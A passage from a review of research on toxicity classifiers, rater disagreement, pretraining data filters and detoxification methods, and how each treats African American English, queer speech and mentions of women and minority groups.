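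Ratings also vary with raters' beliefs. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and fill in questionnaires about their attitudes. Five of the posts were anti-Black but contained no swearing, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate these posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57), as did conservatives (−0.44). Conservatives and people with traditional values tended to find harmless swearing more offensive, but these correlations were weaker (0.17 and 0.25).

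Conservatives could fairly object to parts of this design. The scale counts denying that racial inequality exists as a racist belief, and one of the five posts complains about not getting government benefits "just for being white", which some raters may have read as a political opinion. The evidence on AAE is also weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. In the study with 641 raters, racist beliefs correlated only weakly (0.09) with rating AAE posts as racist, and Black and white raters did not differ in how offensive they found the posts. But in a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, conservatives rated AAE posts as somewhat more offensive.

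In a small pilot, Sap and colleagues compared Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts with people's ratings of how racist the posts were. The scores correlated slightly more with ratings from people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with ratings from people low in them (0.17), a difference just short of statistical significance. Both correlations are low, so Perspective's score is a poor guide to how racist either group finds a post.

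### Reclaimed words and who gets to judge them

Reclaimed slurs are harder still, because the same sentence can be friendly from one author and hostile from another. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) uses 109 templates made from tweets by non-binary users, with different LGBTQ slurs inserted. Six gender-queer raters judged 15.5% of the resulting posts harmful if the author belonged to the group the slur refers to, and 82.4% if the author did not.

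The researchers tested Perspective, Detoxify and three language models on these posts. Where the wording made clear that the author belonged to the group, raters judged only 8% of the posts that Perspective flagged to be harmful. Few posts of this kind were harmful at all, so any imperfect classifier would have done poorly on this measure. Dorn and colleagues had also chosen tweets that Detoxify scored as highly toxic, which made the test deliberately hard, so the results are weak evidence of error rates on ordinary posts.

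Information about the author helped some models. Among posts by authors in the group that Llama 2 flagged as harmful, raters judged 19% to be harmful when the prompt lacked this information, and 40% when it stated the author's group and included four worked examples. A classifier that accepts only text can't use such information, and a developer filtering web pages rarely has it.

Newer studies confirm that a rater's group matters, but they make it harder to say whose rating should count. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) recruited 828 Americans to rate 6,822 posts about eight groups, and each post was rated by both members and non-members of the group it targeted. Members and non-members disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Non-members more often saw harm where members did not, especially in posts about women, Jews and LGBTQ people. For posts about Asians, non-members more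 often missed harm that members saw. Adding raters from outside the targeted group can therefore raise or lower the score, depending on the group.

Suvarna and colleagues propose using group members' ratings as the standard, but members also disagree with each other. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people from Black, LGBTQ and women's communities to judge posts containing a slur that targets their own group. Agreement was between 0.06 and 0.21, depending on the slur, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

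Dorn's raters had agreed far more, at 0.80 on a similar scale for posts by members of the group. This may be partly because they worked from a detailed definition of harm, whereas Chance and colleagues gave their raters no training and asked for personal reactions. Both teams recruited through networks of people who work in AI, so neither sample represents a whole community. Clear instructions can probably make ratings more consistent, but not necessarily fairer, because the ratings may reflect the views of whoever wrote the instructions.

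Disagreement of this kind also appears in larger collections. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) reports that raters' ethnicity and gender are consistent causes of polarised ratings. Averaging those ratings into a single number makes the raters' collective judgement look much more certain than it was.

### Attempts to repair classifiers

If bias enters through the ratings, developers might try to remove it while training the classifier. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, tried several methods on 86,000 tweets. One method trained the classifier alongside a simpler model that saw only the dialect, to discourage the classifier from relying on dialect. Others kept only a third of the training tweets, leaving out those that seemed too easy.

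The researchers also tried correcting the labels. They had GPT-3 rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English, and if a classifier rated the rewritten version harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets labeled toxic. When three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes by hand, they agreed with 84% on average.

| Method | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | Tweets by Black authors flagged | Tweets by white authors flagged | Racial gap, in points |
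|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 5.4 |
| Discouraging reliance on dialect | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 5.1 |
| Dropping tweets that simple classifiers predict correctly | 16.8% | 11.6% | 7.3% | 4.3 |
| Keeping the third that was hardest to learn | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 5.3 |
| Correcting labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 3.7 |

Correcting the labels worked best, but about two-thirds of the racial gap remained. Zhou and colleagues assume that Black and white authors are equally likely to write offensive tweets. If that assumption is wrong, part of the remaining gap isn't an error. They warn against using GPT-3's rewrites in a deployed product, since GPT-3 had probably been trained on little African American English, and they recommend asking speakers of the dialect instead.

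The ordinary classifier also flagged 64.7% of harmless tweets containing swear words. Discouraging it from relying on those words lowered this to 43.7% but reduced overall accuracy from 94.2% to 89.7%. Accuracy fell because swearing did help predict the raters' labels in this collection.

Other studies have also improved classifiers by changing the training data. Elsafoury and Katsigiannis (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, found that the most effective fix was to swap identity mentions in the training texts so that each group appeared equally often and in similar contexts. Suvarna and colleagues trained classifiers on the ratings of targeted groups, and their 8-billion-parameter model matched those groups' judgements better than every existing system they tried. These changes can make a classifier treat groups more equally, but it still measures how offensive a text is.

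### From offensive text to unequal treatment

Two invented sentences show why that matters. A model might argue courteously for excluding women from management by writing, "Women bring such warmth to an office that it would be a shame to burden them with running it." Or it might object rudely to discrimination by writing, "Landlords who turn away Black tenants are racist scum." A toxicity classifier would probably pass the first sentence and flag the second. By Perspective's definition it would be right both times, because only the second is rude.

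Zhou and colleagues show that the toxicity classifier Perspective flags an enthusiastic "Fucking love this" but not a sentence calling Adolf Hitler a great person. Better ratings might correct the Hitler example, since most people would find it offensive. They wouldn't help with unequal treatment that appears only across many texts, such as when most of the managers a model writes about are men.

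Researchers can get closer to measuring bias by comparing toxicity between groups instead of averaging it over all texts. Dhamala, Sun and colleagues (2021) built BOLD for this kind of comparison, using more than 23,000 sentence openings from Wikipedia about professions, genders, races, religions and political ideologies. A language model continues each opening, a classifier scores the continuations, and researchers compare the results for groups such as Muslims and Christians. Researchers can also use BOLD with other scores, as Meta did with a sentiment score for Llama 2.

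One of those other scores is regard, which Sheng, Chang and colleagues introduced in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (2019). Toxicity measures how offensive a text is, sentiment measures its overall mood, and regard measures how it makes a particular group look. The invented sentence "Maria was thrilled that the engineers let her carry their bags" is cheerful and contains nothing rude, but it places Maria below the engineers. A good regard classifier would give it a lower score if Maria were the person of interest. Regard classifiers also learn from human ratings, so they can inherit the raters' blind spots.

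A toxicity gap between groups can also come from the classifier instead of the language model. Suppose a model writes offensive text about groups A and B equally often, 2% of the time, and the classifier catches 80% of it. Suppose also that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless text about A but 6% of harmless text about B, because it reacts to B's name. The measured rates are then:

A: 0.80 × 2% + 0.01 × 98% = 2.6%

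B: 0.80 × 2% + 0.06 × 98% = 7.5%

The researcher would report a gap of almost five points for a model that has none. The numbers are invented, but real classifiers do make this kind of error. In Jigsaw's own early tests, according to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. A researcher can estimate this error by having people check a sample of flagged and unflagged texts for each group.

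### What the comparison gets right, and the trouble with the alternatives

Comparing toxicity between groups still detects one kind of social bias, insulting some groups more often than others, and it takes little effort to run on thousands of texts. Finding no gap is much weaker evidence that a model is unbiased, because the comparison misses biased job recommendations and polite stereotypes.

Hostility and stereotyping may also occur together, which would make the comparison a rough guide to both. Elsafoury (2023), in *Systematic Offensive Stereotyping (SOS) Bias in Language Models*, measured how strongly three small language models linked identity mentions with offensive words. Each model was scored on 1,638 pairs of sentences, such as "You are a dumb Asian" and "You are a friendly Asian", by the share of pairs in which it rated the offensive version as more likely. Models with higher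 scores also tended to score higher on CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark that compares stereotyped sentences with less stereotyped ones. But the pattern varied between gender, race and religion, and with only three models, none of the correlations was statistically significant.

Elsafoury then tried to remove the link with offensive words. The method finds the directions in a model's internal representations that separate sentences containing offensive words from sentences containing nice ones, and subtracts those directions. In the table, 0.5 means the model has no preference, and a higher figure means it prefers the offensive or stereotyped sentence more often.

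| Model | Gender words linked with offensive words | Gender stereotypes (StereoSet) | Racial stereotypes (StereoSet) | Racial stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 0.44 → 0.64 | 0.60 → 0.50 | 0.58 → 0.47 | 0.51 → 0.74 |
| BERT | 0.49 → 0.78 | 0.61 → 0.49 | 0.57 → 0.43 | 0.58 → 0.47 |
| RoBERTa | 0.47 → 0.73 | 0.66 → 0.52 | 0.62 → 0.46 | 0.53 → 0.57 |

For gender, the method strengthened the link with offensive words that it was meant to weaken. This happened in all three models, yet their scores for gender stereotypes on StereoSet, another benchmark, moved close to 0.5. A developer using only one of these measures would have concluded either that gender bias had become much worse or, with StereoSet, that it had almost gone. This is direct evidence against using one measure in place of the other, though it comes from small, old models and artificial sentences.

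Dedicated bias benchmarks gave conflicting results on race, so simply switching to one may not solve the problem. For ALBERT and RoBERTa, StereoSet showed a weaker preference for racial stereotypes after the change, while CrowS-Pairs showed a stronger one. Elsafoury counts every lower score as an improvement, but BERT's StereoSet score for race fell from 0.57 to 0.43, which is equally far from 0.5, the score for no preference. A third benchmark, SEAT, showed no change.

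In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined four bias benchmarks that use contrasting sentences, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. They found that the benchmarks often did not make clear what they measured and relied on unstated assumptions about what a stereotype is. Elsafoury and Katsigiannis accept this criticism and treat bias scores only as initial indicators.

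When a bias benchmark is poor, there is less reason to replace a toxicity score with another automatic score, though the toxicity score is still no better a measure of bias. For a model that writes reference letters, a more relevant test would be to change only the candidate's name and have people compare the letters. That takes more work than running a classifier, and the reviewers would still have to agree on which differences are unfair.

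## Whose text the filters remove

Researchers can rescore text later if its toxicity score in an evaluation is wrong, but text that a pretraining filter wrongly removes is missing from the model's training. Several teams have therefore audited what filters delete.

Audits need to distinguish text about a group from text by its members. A news report on a gay wedding is about gay people, whoever wrote it, while a gay cook's recipe for lentil soup is by a gay person but not about gay people. Researchers can find text about a group by searching for mentions of it. Text by its members is harder to find because most web pages carry little information about their authors. Researchers therefore infer an author's background from dialect or from a description elsewhere on the site.

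### The C4 blocklist

C4's creators started with Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot and dropped pages that were very short or probably not in English. To remove "offensive language", they also dropped every page containing a word on a Shutterstock list meant for search suggestions. Shutterstock had invited people to add words to the list or use it to "spice up your next game of Scrabble".

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens. Deleted pages were therefore about three times as long on average as those that stayed, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. The blocklist also affected the vocabulary of T5, a Google model trained on C4. Its developers derived its tokens from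 the filtered text, so T5 has no token for "sex" and splits the word into "s" and "ex".

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 deleted pages into 50 clusters by their vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Some of the rest contained hate speech, but others covered medicine, law, religion, gaming and infant care.

To study text about groups, they searched for 22 kinds of identity mention and calculated how strongly each was associated with deletion:

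association = log [ p(mention and deletion) / ( p(mention) × p(deletion) ) ]

The value is zero if the mention does not affect whether a page is deleted, and positive if pages with the mention are deleted more often. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "heterosexual", had the highest values, above words for race and ethnicity.

The researchers then read a random sample of 50 deleted pages. They judged 22% of the pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual, including several about same-sex marriage or dating. So most of the deleted pages were the kind of text the list was meant to catch, though with such a small sample either figure could easily be off by ten percentage points.

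To look for text by minority authors, Dodge and colleagues used a dialect classifier that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets and census data on the places the tweets came from. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those classed as white-aligned English.

These figures depend on a poor classifier. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had three native speakers of AAE read 1,054 texts from C4 that the same classifier had labelled AAE. The speakers found features of AAE in 44.7% of the texts where the classifier was 50–60% sure, but in only 23.0% of those where it was more than 90% sure. Many of the texts without AAE features were lists of search terms or of artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. The 42% therefore applies to a mixture of AAE and pages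 that only share some vocabulary with it.

Deas and colleagues still found support for the direction of the result using a separate tool that detects 17 grammatical features of AAE, such as the "be" in "He be driving". All 17 became rarer after the blocklist was applied. But pages classed as AAE made up only 0.11% of the corpus without the blocklist and 0.07% with it, so a model trained without the blocklist would still have had very little AAE in its training data.

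Developers who asked speakers which pages to keep would get different answers. Agreement among the three speakers was 0.19 on whether a text was appropriate for a model to write and −0.02 on whether it was stereotyped, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

### Filters for quality and language

Filters that don't target offensive language can also remove text unevenly. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites, extracted each author's interests, occupation and location, and ran ten filters on another page from the same site. Six filters judged quality, for instance by similarity to Wikipedia, and four judged whether the page was in English.

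One language filter deleted pages from East Asian sites 2.4 times as often as pages from northern European ones. Some of these pages were in English but so full of foreign names or product names that the filters misclassified them, while others mixed English with another language. The quality filters slightly favoured authors in more prestigious occupations.

The rules used for DeepMind's Gopher deleted 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals', although Lucy and colleagues had predicted that organisations' pages would fare better because organisations can pay for editing. They also unexpectedly found no significant link between a country's wealth and its pages' scores.

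They didn't measure race or gender, because few authors state them and guessing risks mistakes. This is a gap, since their method otherwise shows who wrote a text much better than a dialect classifier does. Deas and colleagues partly fill it by studying dialect. They tested 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality, and most were more likely to keep white mainstream English than African American English.

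### Mentions of women and men

Stranisci and Hardmeier compared seven filters on text about named people. They took five samples of about 103,000 documents each from an August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot and used Wikidata, a public database, to find the gender and origin of the people mentioned. They classified these people as Western or "post-colonial", a group that includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table gives the share of mentions that each filter removed.

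| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock's list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase slur list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, a classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
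| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The first five filters are meant to remove harmful text, and nearly all of them removed mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men of the same origin. Perspective removed both at nearly the same rate, using the strict threshold of 0.8 that the researchers chose.

However, filtering barely changes women's share of the text. Women accounted for 21.5% of mentions before filtering and, on these figures, about 21.2% after filtering with Shutterstock's list. The imbalance comes from the web and from Wikidata, which covers more men than women. The quality filter based on OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, would raise women's share to nearly 25%. But it cannot replace a toxicity filter, because it kept 69.3% of the sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful.

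### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

Stranisci and colleagues extended this work to guardrail models and to more kinds of identity mention. They took 102,727 English documents from the same snapshot, split them into sentences, and searched for named people, words for gender identities, and words for nationalities. They then ran seven systems on the sentences:

- **Word lists:** Hatebase, made up of slurs, and Shutterstock's list of mostly sexual words.
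- **Classifiers:** Dolma's, trained on Jigsaw's data, and HateBERT, trained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse.
- **Guardrail models:** Meta's Llama Guard 3, the academic model MD-Judge, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard.

The table shows the percentage of sentences that each system flagged. "Cisgender" means not transgender.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
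| Hatebase | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Shutterstock's list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

Shutterstock's list and the three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people, and mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Stranisci and colleagues attribute Hatebase's lower rate for mentions of transgender people to its vocabulary of slurs against other groups.

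These percentages are so high because the analysis by group covers only 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. Llama Guard flagged 30.1% of the sentences in this set that mention women, not 30.1% of all sentences that mention women. Among sentences that no filter had flagged, the guardrails marked between 1.5% and 4.2% as unsafe.

The preselection may also distort comparisons between groups. Every sentence in the set had triggered at least one filter. If transgender mentions mostly triggered Shutterstock's list, a smaller share of them would tend to trigger Hatebase, even if Hatebase treated both groups alike in ordinary text. The audit therefore shows that several systems react more strongly to some groups in text that a filter had already flagged, but it doesn't show how much of all writing about those groups a filter would delete.

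The figures for regions need even more caution. Shutterstock's list flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central America, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%, whereas Llama Guard flagged only 6.5% of those mentioning Western Europe. The uniformly high rates for Central America may mean that many of those sentences came from a few similar pages, such as sexual advertisements. If so, the margins of error are too narrow, because they were calculated as if each sentence were independent. Only 9,975 sentences mentioned any region, and the researchers analysed regions with as few as 50 sentences.

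The results for non-binary people are unclear because the paper's table and text are inconsistent. Llama Guard's rate is 18.9% in the table, slightly below the rate for men, but 30–32% in the text.

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students, a man and a woman, whether they would remove each of 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of those flagged by filters and 91.3% of those flagged by guardrails. They most often wanted to keep a sentence because it contained practical information, such as a description of how doctors examine warts, which Dolma's classifier had flagged. They also wanted to keep 37 sentences for representing a group and 16 for being first-person testimony.

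The two students gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences, but since most answers were "keep", they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.46. The researchers also deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. These are probably harder than average, so the systems' error rates on ordinary flagged text could be much lower.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the guardrails, because their developers built them to judge conversations and the researchers submitted each sentence as though a user had typed it. The students had to decide whether developers should delete a sentence from a training corpus. Marking an advertisement for cannabis sweets as unsafe in a conversation doesn't mean that developers should delete it from a corpus.

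### How much is pornography?

A group's text may have a high removal rate because the filter makes more mistakes about it, or because more of it is pornography or abuse that the filter is right to remove. Both causes appear in a simple formula:

removal rate = p × h + (1 − p) × f

Suppose a filter catches 90% of the text it is meant to remove and mistakenly removes 3% of acceptable text, and these rates are the same for two groups. If 10% of the first group's text and 2% of the second's is meant to be removed, the filter removes 11.7% of the first group's text and 4.7% of the second's.

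Sexual content seems to explain much of the gap for women. In the 2026 audit, the gap is large for Shutterstock's list of sexual vocabulary and for the guardrails, whose verdicts overlap with that list much more than with the other filters. It is small or absent for Hatebase, HateBERT and Dolma's classifier. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, though it wasn't in the top five before filtering. They accept that removing such text isn't necessarily bad. It might even improve how a model portrays women, or lesbians, by making pornography a smaller part of what it learns about them.

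Pornography is a less convincing explanation for the dialect gap. C4's blocklist includes a reclaimed form of the N-word that appears in lyrics and in friendly talk between Black speakers, so it would delete AAE pages that are neither sexual nor abusive. But Dodge and colleagues didn't hand-check the deleted AAE pages, so nobody can tell from their figures how many were acceptable.

To separate the two causes, researchers would have to take a random sample of text about or by each group, have people mark the acceptable text, and compare the filter's error rate on it, f, across groups. Dodge and colleagues checked by hand how much of the deleted text was harmless, which doesn't give the share of harmless text that was deleted. Stranisci and colleagues report how much their students would have kept for each system but not for each group.

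Much of this filtering also serves a third goal, keeping pornography out of the corpus. That goal is separate from correcting bias and from removing offensive language, since sexual text isn't offensive language unless it also insults or demeans someone. Part of the harm that critics attribute to merging the other two goals may come from an overly broad rule about sexual text. The slur list, which targets offensive language more directly, produced much smaller gaps.

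### Publishing rates and reweighting

Dodge and colleagues recommend not using blocklists on web text at all. Many developers haven't followed this advice, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still describes word lists and lists of banned websites as popular.

Developers who keep their filters could publish removal rates by group, as Stranisci and colleagues propose. Dodge and colleagues made this easier for C4 by releasing it with and without the blocklist, and Deas and colleagues later used those versions to check the blocklist's effect on AAE. Raw removal rates can mislead for the reasons above, so it would be most useful to report how often a filter removes acceptable text about or by each group.

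OpenAI tried to offset the imbalance that filtering caused in the training data for DALL-E 2, an image model released in 2022. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, filtering out violent and sexual images reduced the frequency of "woman" in the remaining captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. When asked for "a ceo", a test model trained on unfiltered images produced more men than women, and one trained on the filtered images produced almost only men. OpenAI suspected that the original images showed women in more sexualised contexts and that its classifiers were biased.

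The company had set its filters to remove too much rather than too little, because teaching a model something later is easier than making it forget. The filters deleted about 5% of the images, most of which broke no rule. OpenAI then reweighted the rest:

1. It trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection. It kept this classifier simple, so that it would learn broad categories and not the filter's exact rule.
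2. It gave each remaining image a weight of P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image). If the classifier gave an 80% chance that an image came from the unfiltered collection, the weight was 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.
3. It multiplied the image's effect on training by that weight, as if the image appeared four times.

After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original levels, and the model behaved much more like the unfiltered one. Reweighting works whether the imbalance came from biased errors or from a real difference in how often the images were sexual. But it only restores the original proportions, so the model would still draw more men than women as chief executives.

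The same approach could work for text, but its benefits are less certain. Dodge and colleagues reported that 58% of AAE pages and 93.8% of white-aligned pages passed C4's blocklist. Giving each remaining AAE page 1.6 times the weight of a white-aligned one would restore the original balance between the two groups. However, many of those pages aren't AAE, so training would also give extra weight to lists of rappers' names. And none of the remaining pages contains a blocked word, so reweighting them couldn't teach the model how people use "twink" among themselves.

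For its next image model, OpenAI instead relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This left more images to train on and, OpenAI says, reduced the bias against generating women, though the company published no figures for the change. An early version of DALL·E 3 tended to draw people as white, young and female when users didn't specify, so OpenAI had ChatGPT add more varied descriptions to users' requests.

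## What detoxification does to a model's handling of minority groups

Audits count the text that filters delete, but a model might still perform well if enough similar text remains. To find out, researchers have to detoxify a model and test how well it handles text by or about different groups. Two teams did this in 2021, and both found that detoxification reduced performance more for minority groups than for other groups.

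### How the main methods work

Training a model only on filtered text is expensive to revise, because changing the filter means training a new model.

Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), a method that takes less compute, continues training a finished model on clean text in the hope of making its output less offensive. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) describes applying it to GPT-2 with about 150,000 web documents.

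Other methods leave the model's parameters alone and steer its choice of words while it writes. PPLM, short for "plug and play language models", trains a toxicity classifier on the model's internal activity. As the model writes, PPLM repeatedly nudges that activity in the direction the classifier considers less toxic. GeDi uses a second, smaller language model to estimate how likely the text is to remain non-toxic after each candidate word. It then changes the main model's probabilities in proportion to:

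p(word) × p(non-toxic | word)^ω

The exponent ω sets the strength of the steering. Suppose the main model considers two words equally likely, but the second model gives one a 90% chance of keeping the text non-toxic and the other only 50%. With ω = 1, the favoured word becomes 1.8 times as likely as the other. With ω = 10, it becomes 357 times as likely. Strong steering can therefore turn a moderate bias in the second model into a near-ban on the words it rates as more toxic.

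### Training on filtered text

Welbl and colleagues tested their 1.4-billion-parameter models on Wikipedia sentences about people and on tweets in two varieties of English. They measured loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity. The standard model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering the training data raised the loss for both groups of sentences, but more for those about female actors.

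Loss also rose more for text about marginalised ethnic groups than for text about European Americans. It rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, although the standard model's loss had been lower on that text (3.46) than on text about European Americans (3.68). The larger rise therefore does not necessarily mean that the filtered model predicted text about Hispanic Americans less well than text about European Americans.

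On tweets, the standard model already had a loss of 5.53 for AAE and 4.77 for white-aligned English (perplexities of about 252 and 118), and filtering widened this gap. The standard model's developers had trained it on the version of C4 from which the blocklist had already removed a large share of the pages classed as AAE, so it was not a neutral baseline.

The strictest filter also made the model worse in general, roughly to the level of an unfiltered model a third of its size. On the documents that Perspective API scored as least toxic, loss rose by 0.17, raising perplexity by about 19%. On the most toxic documents, loss rose by 0.9, making perplexity about two and a half times as high. A filter is supposed to make a model worse at predicting insults, but this becomes a problem when the classifier also labels harmless text as toxic.

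Filtering also helped people who write in AAE. When the researchers used AAE tweets as prompts, the share that led to at least one toxic continuation out of 25 fell from 72% to 22%. For white-aligned tweets, it fell from 59% to 14%. These scores suggest that the filtered model still responded more toxically to AAE prompts, but human raters found no clear difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave its continuations an average toxicity of 0.02 for AAE prompts and 0.04 for white-aligned ones, with margins of error as large as the difference.

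Human ratings also showed that the toxicity score becomes less useful as a model becomes less toxic. After strong detoxification, most of the outputs that Perspective scored as very likely toxic were acceptable to the raters. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the most strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5. A developer who kept trying to lower the score would increasingly discourage the model from mentioning gay people.

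Loss can miss bias as well. Suppose a developer throws away every output that mentions a female actor and has the model try again. This would be a severe bias, but Welbl and colleagues prove that if the filter accepts at least a share ε of outputs, the loss per token on a text of n tokens can rise by at most:

−ln(ε) / n

If the filter accepts 1% of outputs and the text is 50 tokens long, the limit is only 0.09. A large gap in loss between groups is therefore good evidence of bias, but finding a small gap is only weak evidence of fairness.

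### Further training and steering

Xu and colleagues detoxified GPT-2 medium with DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and an output filter that kept the least toxic of ten continuations. They tested the models on AAE tweets and their equivalents in white-aligned English. They also collected 1,000 tweets that mentioned identities such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perspective had rated all of these tweets non-toxic, so a good detoxification method should have had little effect on them.

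Detoxification raised perplexity on every type of text tested, but by different amounts. PPLM multiplied it by 2.1 on white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets with identity mentions. Without steering, perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on white-aligned English. Under the strongest GeDi steering the researchers plotted, the ratio was nearly 400.

That figure is so large partly because a steered model gives some words a probability close to zero, and a few such words in a tweet can raise perplexity enormously, even if the model's own sentences are still readable. At GeDi's default setting, perplexity was nearly infinite, so Xu and colleagues used a setting one-hundredth as strong to compare GeDi with the other methods.

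So they also asked crowd workers to compare continuations from the detoxified models with continuations from ordinary GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each variety of English. All four methods reduced toxicity, but every method except DAPT made the continuations less fluent, and quality was consistently lower for AAE prompts. Every detoxified model tended to change the subject when given an AAE prompt. For one tweet about confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, GeDi's continuation of the AAE version began "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors", while its continuation of the white-aligned version was a recognisable sentence.

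Some of this damage may have occurred because the researchers trained the detoxification methods on comments from news sites but tested them on tweets. This mismatch could explain why quality fell for both varieties of English, but it doesn't easily explain why it fell further for AAE.

Xu and colleagues blame the data used to train the classifiers. Raters who don't know AAE often misjudge it as toxic. Many abusive comments are also about minorities, so words like "Muslim" often appear next to abuse, and a classifier may learn to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity. DAPT then trains the model on text with fewer such words, while PPLM and GeDi steer it away from them.

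This explanation fits the earlier findings on raters and the over-flagging that Stranisci and colleagues found in newer filters. But Xu and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with a fairer classifier, which would have tested it directly. They expect the same problem whenever developers steer a model with biased data. For example, a classifier that associates some racial groups with negative sentiment could make a model avoid those groups when a developer only wants it to sound cheerful.

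### Do the results hold for newer models?

Both studies date from 2021 and used small models without the post-training that chatbots get today. Replications on models from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. Researchers are still developing steering methods, but *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* also evaluates models without safety training, so it is weak evidence about current chatbots.

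The size of the damage probably varies a lot between models. *UniDetox* (2025) reports that one steering method raised the perplexity of OPT-6.7B's text to 52.35 but affected the similarly sized Llama 2 7B much less. A current model may therefore not show anything like the 400-fold gap.

The nearest recent test, *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025), concerns queer slang. It collected 3,405 harmless examples from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles, and measured how well models of about a billion parameters, trained on 25 different corpora, predicted them. It also tested the models on WinoQueer, a benchmark of stereotypes about LGBTQ people. Models that gave less stereotyped answers tended to predict the slang worse, though the correlation was weak (−0.34) and not statistically significant. If the correlation is real, a developer could reduce hostile portrayals of a group and still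 have a model that understands the group's language poorly.

Veloso and colleagues also tested whether slang terms with higher toxicity scores were harder for a model trained on the Dolma corpus to predict, as Xu and colleagues would expect. These terms were not significantly harder to predict, but terms that Dolma's quality filter rated poorly were. Veloso and colleagues suspect that quality filters remove more queer slang from training data than toxicity filters do. Alternatively, the result may arise because sentences with high quality scores resemble ordinary prose, which is easier for any model to predict.

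*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models tend to use the grammatical features of AAE too rarely. The study doesn't establish whether detoxification is responsible, and a shortage of AAE in the training data would have the same effect.

One recent experiment suggests, by contrast, that removing toxic text can reduce bias. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, trained very small models on a corpus of about 100 million words, in which classifiers marked 3.39% of sentences as toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences made the model less likely to prefer stereotyped sentences on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences reduced bias less, so the smaller corpus alone doesn't explain the result.

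This is compatible with Welbl and colleagues' findings, because the two teams measured different things. A model can become less likely to repeat stereotypes about Black people and also worse at processing text they write. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs have known flaws, and the models were far smaller than those used in any product, but the experiment is some evidence for treating the two goals together. It also filtered single sentences, which spares more harmless text than deleting whole documents.

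### Models that need to know offensive language

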